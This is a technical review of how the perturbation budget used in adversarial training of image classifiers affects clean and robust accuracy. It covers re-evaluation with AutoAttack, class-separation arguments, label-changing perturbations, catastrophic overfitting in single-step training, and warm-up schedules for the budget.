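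Wang and Zhang trained CIFAR-10 models this way at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 brightness levels and tested them all at 8. Training at 4 gave the best results, apparently improving both clean and robust accuracy over training at 8. Averaged over three runs, the models trained at 4 scored 93.0% on clean images and 60.1% against 100-step PGD, while those trained at 8 scored 90.8% and 52.9%. Longer training at 4 raised robust accuracy to 63.7%. Training at 4 also beat training at 8 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

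Croce and Hein re-tested two of the released models, both trained at 4/255. The paper had reported robust accuracies of 58.6% and 66.9% for them at 8/255.

| Attack at 8/255 | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PGD on the cross-entropy loss | 59.1% | 69.6% |
| Adaptive PGD on the score-difference ratio, aimed at each wrong class | 33.6% | 29.7% |
| FAB | 31.2% | 29.1% |
| Square Attack | 64.2% | 66.8% |
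| AutoAttack (all four combined) | 29.4% | 26.9% |

The attack on the cross-entropy loss roughly reproduced the published figures, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did little better. Testing the models with only those two attacks would have revealed nothing wrong. The altered labels may be the reason, since Cheng and colleagues observed that models trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against an attack that compares class scores directly. Wang and Zhang had run such an attack for up to 1,000 steps, but their best model still had 59.3% accuracy.

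The re-test refutes the reported level of robustness. Both models fell well below the 44.0% that AutoAttack measured for Mądry and colleagues' model, which was trained at 8/255. The re-test also removes the evidence for the ranking of budgets, because Wang and Zhang ranked them using attacks that proved too weak. But it doesn't show that 8/255 is the better budget for bilateral training, because Croce and Hein tested no bilateral model trained at 8/255, and such a model might have dropped just as far.

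Wang and Zhang noticed that single-step training with larger budgets of 12 or 16 levels on CIFAR-10 suffered from gradient masking and from label leaking, where the model learns to read the correct label off the perturbation. The poor result at 12 may therefore reflect a failed training attack more than an excessive budget. For ordinary PGD training, there is evidence against using a smaller budget than the one tested. Clarysse and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues as showing that robust error rises sharply when the training budget is below the evaluation budget.

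### When there are too few examples

With little data, training with the same budget used in testing can leave a model less robust than ordinary training would. Clarysse and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier under what they call directed attacks, which use their budget on the part of the input that determines the class. Examples include a small black mask over an object and motion blur on a flying bird.

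In the model, one feature equals +r/2 or −r/2 and always has the sign of the correct label. The other features are pure noise. The attacker can move the informative feature by up to ε < r/2, so a classifier that uses only that feature is never wrong. Training picks the linear classifier with the largest margin on the attacked training examples.

Take r = 12, about 1,000 noise features of variance 1, and 50 training examples. With so few points in so many dimensions, the noise alone can separate the two classes in the training set, leaving the examples about 4.5 units from the boundary. The informative feature separates them by 6 units before the attack and by 6 − ε after it. The largest-margin classifier weights the two sources in proportion to these distances. At a training budget of 0 the proportion is 6 to 4.5, in favour of the informative feature. At a training budget of 4 it is 2 to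 4.5, so the classifier relies mostly on noise that means nothing for new inputs. The error at an evaluation budget of ε_test is then approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(6-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(6-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{4.5}\right)$$

At an evaluation budget of 4, this gives an error of about 0.4% after ordinary training, 4% after training at a budget of 2, and 19% after training at the matching budget of 4. Training on attacked examples makes the classifier less sensitive to the attack, but only by making it use the informative feature less, and the extra mistakes on unaltered inputs outweigh the gain. By the theorem, the error rises with the training budget whenever there are fewer examples than noise features. Matching the budgets was optimal in the linear example with 101 features, but there the classifier was given the true means.

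The reversal also appears on real images. Clarysse and colleagues attacked small subsets of CIFAR-10 with 2×2-pixel black masks. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were few images and a lower one when there were many.

This is a reason to compare against an ordinary model when data are scarce and the attack hides or degrades the object. It applies much less to the usual l-infinity test. An l-infinity attack on an ordinary image classifier may move the image only slightly in the direction that truly separates the classes, and the theorem does not cover such an attack. The proof does extend to small changes in the l-1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

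### Budgets for blur, noise and weather

Training at a smaller budget can also help when test images are corrupted without an attacker. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) tested models on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions, such as noise and weather effects. Models trained at smaller budgets did better on all kinds of corruption, and accuracy fell on almost all of them once the training budget passed 1 or 2 brightness levels. This happened even though the corruptions change the pixels by more than a typical adversarial budget allows.

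The size of a corruption is a poor guide to the training budget because corruptions are not chosen to fool the model. An adversarial change of eight levels pushes every pixel in a harmful direction, while random noise of the same size pushes some pixels one way and some the other, so much of its effect cancels. A model trained at a large budget loses clean accuracy in exchange for protection that is seldom needed against corruptions.

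A well-chosen small budget can still be useful. According to *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), adversarial training with a suitable radius is a strong baseline that improves accuracy on corrupted images and calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It worked better than adding Gaussian noise to the training images, because models trained on such noise overfitted to the noise level used. Combining adversarial training with other data augmentation methods improved the results further. Someone preparing a model for both bad weather and attackers may therefore have to choose between two quite different budgets.

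### An attacker with an unknown budget

A defender usually does not know how large a change an attacker will make. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes a common worry, the "robustness cliff", that a model trained at ε might lose most of its robustness against an attacker with a budget slightly above ε. This would happen if training gave most images a margin only slightly larger than ε.

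The CIFAR-10 models of Ding and colleagues show no such sharp drop. The model trained at 8/255 loses 21 points of accuracy as the test budget rises from 4/255 to 8/255, 20 points from 8/255 to 12/255, and 14 points from 12/255 to 16/255. Its accuracy declines at much the same rate on both sides of the training budget.

A smaller network on an easier dataset behaved differently. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss. The attack was twenty-step PGD with three restarts.

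| Training budget | Clean | Robust at 0.1 | Robust at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The network trained at 0.1 loses 13 points of accuracy as the test budget rises from 0 to 0.1, and another 65 as it rises from 0.1 to 0.2. With accuracy measured at only two nonzero budgets, we can't tell whether the second drop comes just past 0.1 or is spread over the whole interval. The network trained at 0.2 is more accurate at both budgets, and its clean accuracy is less than two points lower, so training with a larger budget than the one tested seems to help here.

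That conclusion should be checked with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, which Durgule did not run. Durgule measured how well the gradients agreed from one PGD step to the next, where 1 means the same direction. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Gradients that change direction this quickly can make PGD less effective, which would make the second network look more robust than it is.

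Wong and colleagues proposed varying the training budget from image to image. Their attacks move brightness between neighbouring pixels, and the budget limits the total amount moved multiplied by the distance. A budget of 0.1 allows 10% of an image's brightness to move by one pixel. During training on CIFAR-10, each attack starts with a budget of 0.01, which grows by half every five steps until the attack succeeds or 50 steps have passed, when the budget is 0.38. The model then trains on the first adversarial example found. Images farther from the decision boundary therefore get larger changes, and the model does not have to train on changes it could not learn to withstand.

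The resulting model classified 76% of images correctly at a budget of 0.1, compared with 3% for an ordinary model, and its clean accuracy was 80.7%. Wong and colleagues did not train a comparable model at a fixed budget, so these figures show that adversarial training works against this kind of attack, but not that varying the budget prevents a sharp drop in accuracy.

Another option is to train several models at different budgets and combine their predictions by voting. Ding and colleagues measured 87.4% clean accuracy for such an ensemble, and 47.0% and 15.1% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 16/255. All three figures are slightly above those of the single model trained at 8/255. But an ensemble takes much more compute to train and run, and Ding and colleagues caution that their attacks may not have been fully effective against it.

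### Averaging accuracy over budgets

If the evaluation budget is uncertain, one can average over it. Ding and colleagues averaged clean accuracy with robust accuracy at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. By that measure the model trained at 16/255 beats the one trained at 8/255, 28.3% to 27.3%. Ngnawé and colleagues define a continuous version, expected robustness, over all budgets from zero to a target ε_g:

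$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}(f)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}(f)\,d\varepsilon$$

Acc_ε(f) is the accuracy of model f under attack at budget ε. Expected robustness is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, divided by the width of the budget range. In practice, one measures accuracy at several budgets and joins the points with straight lines.

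In this formula, an image's contribution to the average depends on its margin m, which is counted as zero if the model already gets the image wrong. The image remains correctly classified at every budget below m, so it contributes min(m, ε_g)/ε_g. If the target ε_g is 8/255, raising a margin from 1/255 to 3/255 increases the average as much as raising one from 5/255 to 7/255, but neither change affects ordinary robust accuracy at ε_g. Increasing a margin beyond the target does not raise the average further.

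The choice of target can decide which model wins. Applying the straight-line estimate to the accuracies that Ding and colleagues measured gives the following:

| Range of evaluation budgets | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8/255 | 66.8% | 57.7% |
| 0 to 16/255 | 47.4% | 45.9% |
| 0 to 32/255 | 25.3% | 27.4% |

The model trained at 8/255 has the better average over budgets up to the target, even when the target is 16/255. It is ten points worse at 16/255 itself, but its advantage at small budgets more than makes up the difference. Someone who cares about this average may therefore do better by training with a budget below the target.

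Ngnawé and colleagues present the measure as a more realistic threat model, in which some inputs are unaltered and others are changed by varying amounts. The budgets need not be equally likely. Putting all the weight on zero gives clean accuracy, and putting it all on ε_g gives the usual robust accuracy. Equal weights are hard to justify for a single determined attacker, who has no reason to stop at 2/255 if 8/255 is available. They make more sense when many people or processes alter the inputs and the defender cannot tell how large each change will be.

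Training can also target this average directly by drawing a new budget at random between zero and ε_g for each pass through the data. By the argument for equal budgets, this should give the best expected robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues tried it when adapting ordinary pretrained models to new tasks, but the models often learned the new task poorly except on relatively easy datasets. They attribute this to large budgets that can occur early in training, before the model has adapted to the task.

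## When the budget is too large to satisfy

Researchers call a training budget too large for three different reasons:

- The balls around two images of different classes overlap. A picture in the overlap would need both labels, so no classifier can meet the training objective.
- A permitted change alters what the picture really shows, and training then teaches the model the wrong label for the altered picture.
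- A classifier that withstands the budget exists, but training does not find it.

Two balls of radius ε overlap when their centres are at most 2ε apart. If the centres have different labels, any image in the overlap has changed or lost at least one of them, since a picture halfway between a bird and a deer can't clearly show both. Labels can also change without any such overlap in the data. For example, an attacker may be able to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 even if no real 5 looks much like that 3.

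### The overlap argument

Balaji and colleagues blame overlap for the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. Their argument has four steps.

1. Training at a budget ε requires the classifier to give every picture within ε of a training image the same label as that image.
2. At commonly used budgets, the balls around some training images contain pictures of another class. Their example is a CIFAR-10 "bird" whose ball at 8/255 contains a "deer" that is not in the training set.
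3. Deer like this one will turn up among new images, and a classifier that meets the requirement around the bird must call them birds.
4. Other training images are far from every other class and could withstand changes well beyond 8/255.

Balaji and colleagues give each image its own budget because they conclude that 8/255 is too large for some images and needlessly small for others. As evidence, they show training images for which their method chose a small budget. Many look ambiguous, and an attack at 16/255 makes them look like another class. But the attack created these altered images. Overlap between classes would explain a loss of clean accuracy only if the ball around a photograph of a bird, for example, contained real photographs of deer.

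### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the l-infinity distance from every image in four datasets to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest of these distances. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Twice the typical budget (2ε) | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
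|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All these distances exceed 2ε, so the balls do not overlap. The exceptions are a handful of very noisy images and duplicates in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which Yang and colleagues left out. If two identical images have different labels, no classifier can get both right, even with a budget of zero.

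The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels, so their perturbation balls would first touch at a budget of about 27/255. No test image is within 56 levels of a training image from another class, so none falls inside another class's ball at a budget of 8/255. Training at that budget still lowers clean accuracy on the test images by about ten points, so such overlap cannot be the cause.

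Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2ε apart. This classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. Suppose a bird is at least 54 levels from every deer and an attacker moves it by 8. The altered picture is 8 levels from the original and, by the triangle inequality, at least 46 from every deer, so the classifier still labels it a bird.

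However, this classifier needs the distance to every image a class could contain, and a training set contains only some of those images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be well separated from other classes and still be closer to an example of one of them than to any example of its own class. Labeling that image by its nearest training example would give the wrong class. The proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists but doesn't show that it can be learned from 50,000 images.

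The measurements do not rule out overlap among unseen images because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a finite sample cannot prove that the classes are separated everywhere. But if even 0.03% of new CIFAR-10 images were within 56 levels of a training image from another class, a test set of 10,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Such images must therefore be rare, and they can explain only a tiny part of a ten-point loss. The overlap argument may be stronger for other datasets. *SORA* reports shorter distances between classes in PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, than in CIFAR-10.

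Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the training methods, which leave large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed these gaps for TRADES and robust self-training and improved test accuracy both with and without an attack. The large gap that Cheng and colleagues measured for their VGG-16 fits this explanation.

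### Training beyond the true margin

When the perturbation balls around examples from different classes overlap, training cannot fit every example robustly. Cheng and colleagues show this with two artificial classes that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training finds nearly the best line at ε = 1, but at ε = 4 it finds one that separates the classes badly.

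Eight points on a number line show how a budget can be too large to satisfy. One class lies at −3.5, −3, −2.5 and −1.75, and the other at 1.75, 7, 8 and 9. A boundary at 0 classifies all eight correctly and withstands every change up to 1.75. At ε = 4, a boundary between the classes would have to be at least 4 away from both −1.75 and 1.75, which is impossible because those points are only 3.5 apart.

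With the boundary still at 0, five points are within 4 of it, so an attacker can push all five across. With the boundary at 2.5, only the point at 1.75 fails under attack. Training that minimizes errors under attack therefore moves the boundary to 2.5. This puts the point at 1.75 on the wrong side even without an attack, so clean accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%.

The example shows what an impossible budget does, but it isn't evidence that 8/255 is impossible on CIFAR-10. In the example, ε is more than twice the margin, while on CIFAR-10, half the smallest measured distance is more than three times the usual budget.

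### Changes that alter the true label

On MNIST, perturbations can change an image's label even at budgets where the balls do not overlap. The customary budget of ε = 0.3 gives 2ε = 0.6, below the smallest distance between images of different classes, 0.737. Yet in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned some digits into others within that budget.

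For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%.

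A classifier's prediction should change when the true class does, but adversarially trained models often keep the same prediction, which Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance. On the digits that the program had successfully changed at 0.3, an ordinary network's predictions matched the new human label 33% of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did.

That comparison covers only 21 digits, but models trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4 showed the same trend. The larger the training budget, the less often the model agreed with people about the changed digits. Even models trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

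Mathematical guarantees do not prevent this problem. One published model came with a proof that its accuracy on the MNIST test set was at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on 100 digits that their program altered at that budget. The model's answer matched the original label for 96 of them, but matched the label people gave for only 63. On the hand-altered digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label even when the digit has become a different one.

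Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks in the comparison all classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the altered digits have no counterparts in the test set. A model can also rely on features that work only in such tidy data. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4, but it is weak evidence of an 8 elsewhere. Training on rotated and shifted digits made models agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended model did.

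For photographs, the budget at which labels change is less clear. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Random noise of the same size usually leaves the class obvious, so a single number cannot separate harmless changes from harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always separates them is as hard as solving the classification task.

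Even on the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, an attack may change the correct label of some images, since some attacked images fool people too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested people only on the images that a model with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack got wrong, so its results do not show that a typical image changes class. They do suggest that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

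### Changing the target labels

If some perturbations within the budget change an input's true class, one remedy is to stop requiring the original label for them. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) do this in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where they judge that some attacked images look unchanged and others partly resemble another class.

Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%, but raised accuracy at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7% under GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient-based attack. The same change made TRADES worse on both measures: clean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.3%, and accuracy at 16/255 fell from 19.3% to 10.1%. Perturbations that change an image's true label can't fully explain the drop at 16/255, because TRADES training at 8/255 had already produced a model with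 19.3% accuracy at that budget.

Addepalli and colleagues raise the budget during training. Up to 12/255, they train the model to make the same prediction for the original and the attacked image. Above 12/255, they alternate between two kinds of attack.

One attack is free to change how the image looks. The program first computes a perturbation δ_ref at a reference budget at least as large as the final one, then clips it to the current budget to make the training image. The model's target for this image is a mixture of two of its own predictions:

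$$\text{target}=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\delta_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the model gives the original image a 90% probability of bird and 5% of deer, but gives the strongly altered version 30% and 60%. With α = 0.8, the target is 78% bird and 16% deer. The model is still trained to favour "bird", but it may become less certain as the image begins to resemble a deer.

The other attack includes a penalty for changing the image's appearance, as measured by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. The resulting images should still look like the originals, so the model has to keep its original prediction for them.

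Using the mixed target means treating the model's own prediction as a reasonable substitute for a person's. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by observing that large attacks on a robust model tend to produce images that look like the new class. Early in training, or on images the model handles poorly, its prediction could be wrong.

The next table separates the effect of the new targets from the effect of the rest of the method. The baseline is TRADES combined with training against small harmful changes to the network's weights. All models are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

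| Training method | Clean | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Without mixed targets | 79.3% | 50.6% | 23.7% | 31.2% |
| Without mixed targets or LPIPS | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |

The full method is more robust than the baseline at almost the same clean accuracy. Together, the mixed targets and LPIPS add three points of clean accuracy and about one point of robust accuracy at 8/255. But they lower robust accuracy at 16/255, so they don't explain the method's gain there. The lower accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 might be acceptable if some of those attacks change the image's true class. However, accuracy is also slightly lower under Square Attack, which Addepalli and colleagues consider better at preserving the class.

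They also found that high-contrast images can tolerate a larger budget because they keep their apparent class even under large changes, while low-contrast images lose it under smaller ones. Their method's advantage over the baseline was larger on high-contrast images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can also fail at a budget that a network can withstand. In catastrophic overfitting, which mostly affects training with single-step attacks such as FGSM, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero, often within one pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Robust overfitting is a slower decline. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that during catastrophic overfitting, a model loses almost all the features it had learned to share between classes.

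On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, *SORA* reports 0% accuracy under AutoAttack after FGSM training, but 46.2% after training the same type of network with ten-step PGD. The budget is therefore achievable for that network, and FGSM training fails because its attack takes only a single step.

FGSM moves an image a fixed distance in one direction, which works well if the loss keeps rising along the way. Suppose instead that the loss follows a parabola that peaks after 6 brightness levels and returns to its starting value after 12. At a budget of 4/255, the step ends at the highest loss within reach. At 8/255, it overshoots the peak, but the loss is still higher than at the start. At 16/255, it ends where the loss is lower than on the unaltered image. Training on that last image does little to reduce the loss at the peak, where a multi-step attack can still succeed.

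*SORA* reports this kind of overshooting in a network trained with FGSM. The network classified 38.2% of images correctly under FGSM at 3/255 and 91.3% at 5/255, but its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at both budgets. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to handle certain step lengths instead of all perturbations within the budget. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the effect to a backdoor, where a model learns to respond to a particular trigger.

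### Single-step training from 4/255 to 16/255

*SORA* compares four single-step methods designed to prevent this collapse. ATAS takes shorter steps on images with large gradients. MultiGrad computes gradients from three random starting points and changes only the pixel values where all three gradients have the same sign. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before its step and does not clip the result back to the ball. The paper's own method, also called SORA, estimates how sharply the loss curves and shortens the step when necessary. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and its last column gives clean accuracy at the largest budget.

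| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Clean, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 8.9% | 83.9% |
| MultiGrad | 66.5% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| N-FGSM | 66.4% | 48.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% | 61.2% |
| SORA | 66.9% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% | 67.7% |

The MultiGrad figure at 8/255 comes from the paper's main results. The comparison across budgets lists 43.3% there, which is the method's AutoAttack score.

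The networks in each column must have been tested at the same budget they were trained with. Elsewhere in the paper, N-FGSM training at 8/255 gives 61.4% accuracy at 5/255 and 44.3% at 9/255, so a network trained at only 4/255 could hardly keep 66.4% at 8/255. Part of the decline from left to right therefore reflects a harder test, and the fairest comparison is between methods in the same column.

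At 4/255, all four methods are within about five points of each other. At 12/255, ATAS is about 25 points behind the others, and its results vary widely between runs. MultiGrad still works at 12/255 but collapses completely at 16/255. N-FGSM still has 29.2% robust accuracy at 16/255, so even single-step training can work at this budget. Ten-step PGD is strong enough to show that ATAS and MultiGrad have collapsed, but AutoAttack would probably lower the N-FGSM and SORA figures, as it does by almost five points each at 8/255.

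N-FGSM also trains on changes larger than its stated budget. Its noise can move a pixel value by up to 2ε and its step by another ε, so with a budget of 16/255 the total can reach 48/255. SORA's changes can be just as large. The extra variation makes it harder for a network to learn a single step length. Raising the budget gradually is another possible remedy.

The budget at which single-step training begins to fail varies with the network. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start gave 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on one network and 0% on a wider one. Longer training can matter too. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a newer single-step method, with one of its settings, collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The data can matter even more. On PathMNIST at 8/255, N-FGSM had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for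 SORA and 50.7% for ten-step PGD training.

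## Warm-up and ramp schedules

During epoch t of training, where an epoch is one pass through the data, a budget schedule sets the training budget to a fraction α(t) of the target:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_{\text{target}}$$

With a fixed budget, α(t) is always 1. A rising schedule lets the network train on small perturbations before large ones.

### How schedules raise the budget

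The simplest schedule is a linear ramp, which many papers call a warm-up. It raises the budget by the same amount every epoch and reaches the target after D epochs, so α(t) = min(t/D, 1). Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, tested a linear and a cosine ramp:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(t)=(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{t}{D}+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

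$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(t)=\frac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi t}{D}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

The schedule clips both values to the range from zero to the target. If ε_max is above the target, the budget reaches the target before the D epochs are over. If ε_min is below zero, the budget stays at zero for a while before rising.

Their periodic schedule repeats the ramp. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs and restarted the ramp after epochs 100 and 150, resetting the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) each time. They saved the model at the end of each period and combined the three models' predictions.

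Ngnawé and colleagues use a ramp with two hinges, at epochs T₁ and T₂:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

Training runs for 50 epochs with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. If the target budget is 4/255, the network trains only on unaltered images until epoch 12. The budget then rises by 0.16/255 per epoch, to 1.28/255 at epoch 20 and 2.88/255 at epoch 30, and stays at 4/255 from epoch 37. Setting T₁ to zero gives the ordinary linear ramp, and setting both to zero gives a fixed budget.

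Addepalli and colleagues, whose method for 16/255 mixes two kinds of attack, start the budget at a quarter of the target rather than at zero. They hold it there for the first quarter of training and then raise it linearly until the last epoch. At epoch t of T, the budget is max(1/4, t/T) times the target. They believe the constant budget at the start builds robustness faster and the later increase keeps training stable.

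The next table compares these schedules for a 50-epoch run with a target of 8/255, in which the linear and cosine ramps last 40 epochs. All budgets are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Epoch | Linear ramp | Cosine ramp | Two-hinge ramp | Quarter-budget start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 6 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
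| 50 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Ramps have also been used in certified training, which produces networks with mathematically provable robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues cite a 2018 certified training method by Gowal and colleagues that uses a linear ramp.

### Why training can stall at a large budget

Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the adversarial loss changes with the weights. Their simplest illustration has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^{θx}). An attacker with budget ε can move the input anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The worst input is 1 + ε if θ is positive and 1 − ε if θ is negative. When θ rises through zero, the worst input jumps from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the slope of the loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. The slope goes from 0.2 to 0.8 at ε = 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 at ε = 1.2.

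Deep networks can have the same kind of jump. Under standard smoothness assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that the gradients of the adversarial loss at two settings of the weights satisfy

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradient can change with the weights and with the input. At ε = 0, two nearly identical settings of the weights must have nearly identical gradients. At a positive budget, the gradients may differ by as much as 2εL_θx however close the settings are, because the worst-case image may change. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering. It makes the last gradient a poor guide to the next step, and a worse one as the budget grows.

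The one-weight example also shows how a network can end up ignoring its input. At ε = 1.2, the loss falls as θ increases to zero and then rises, so the best weight is zero and the model gives every input the same output. Liu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, a constant classifier is optimal once the budget is large enough. The proof does not cover deep networks, but their initial weights are usually small, which makes them nearly constant classifiers, and a large budget can keep them that way. During the first 2,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and both the weights and the training error changed more slowly. Late in training, larger budgets gave larger gradients, and the weights kept fluctuating instead of settling.

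Some networks get stuck permanently during adversarial training. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Training tends to produce dead units, which output zero for every image, because no attack can change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the network's output is constant and no gradient reaches earlier layers. Liu and colleagues saw this mostly in narrow networks trained at large budgets.

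Ding and colleagues give a different reason, based on margins. Most margins are close to zero when training starts, so a fixed budget exceeds nearly all of them. When the budget exceeds an image's margin, a weight update may not increase that margin. A slow ramp gives the margins time to grow. However, some images remain close to the decision boundary throughout training, so a schedule shared by all images cannot stay below every margin.

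Both explanations concern early training. Once the ramp reaches the target budget, the loss is the same function of the weights as with a fixed budget, including its jumps. A ramp can therefore help only by giving the network a better starting point for training at the full budget.

Training can stall even when the budget is not unusually large. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) studies training data in which each label names only a class the image does not belong to. Adversarial training on such labels failed with every loss function tried. Early in training, the first-layer gradients were tiny and pointed in very different directions for different images. The proposed remedy combines a budget warm-up with attacks based on the model's own predicted labels.

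### Very large budgets

On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues compared fixed budgets with a linear ramp from zero over 50 epochs, which they call PGDLS (PGD with linear scaling). The table uses the same combined attacks as their earlier comparison of fixed budgets.

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, fixed | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| 8/255, ramp | 85.6% | 46.2% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
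| 16/255, fixed | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| 16/255, ramp | 70.7% | 47.0% | 21.7% | 6.5% |
| 24/255, fixed | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| 24/255, ramp | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |

When the budget is fixed at 24/255, training collapses and the network is about as accurate as random guessing among ten classes. With the ramp, the network reaches 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. The ramp must therefore have led the weights to a region that training at the full budget from the start did not reach.

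The ramp restored accuracy on clean images and at smaller budgets, but at the target of 24/255 both models score 9.7%, slightly less than a classifier that always gives the same answer. The ramped model is also hard to recommend over one trained at a fixed 16/255, which has ten points more clean accuracy and only one point less robust accuracy at 16/255. At targets of 8/255 and 16/255, the ramp changes every figure by less than two points.

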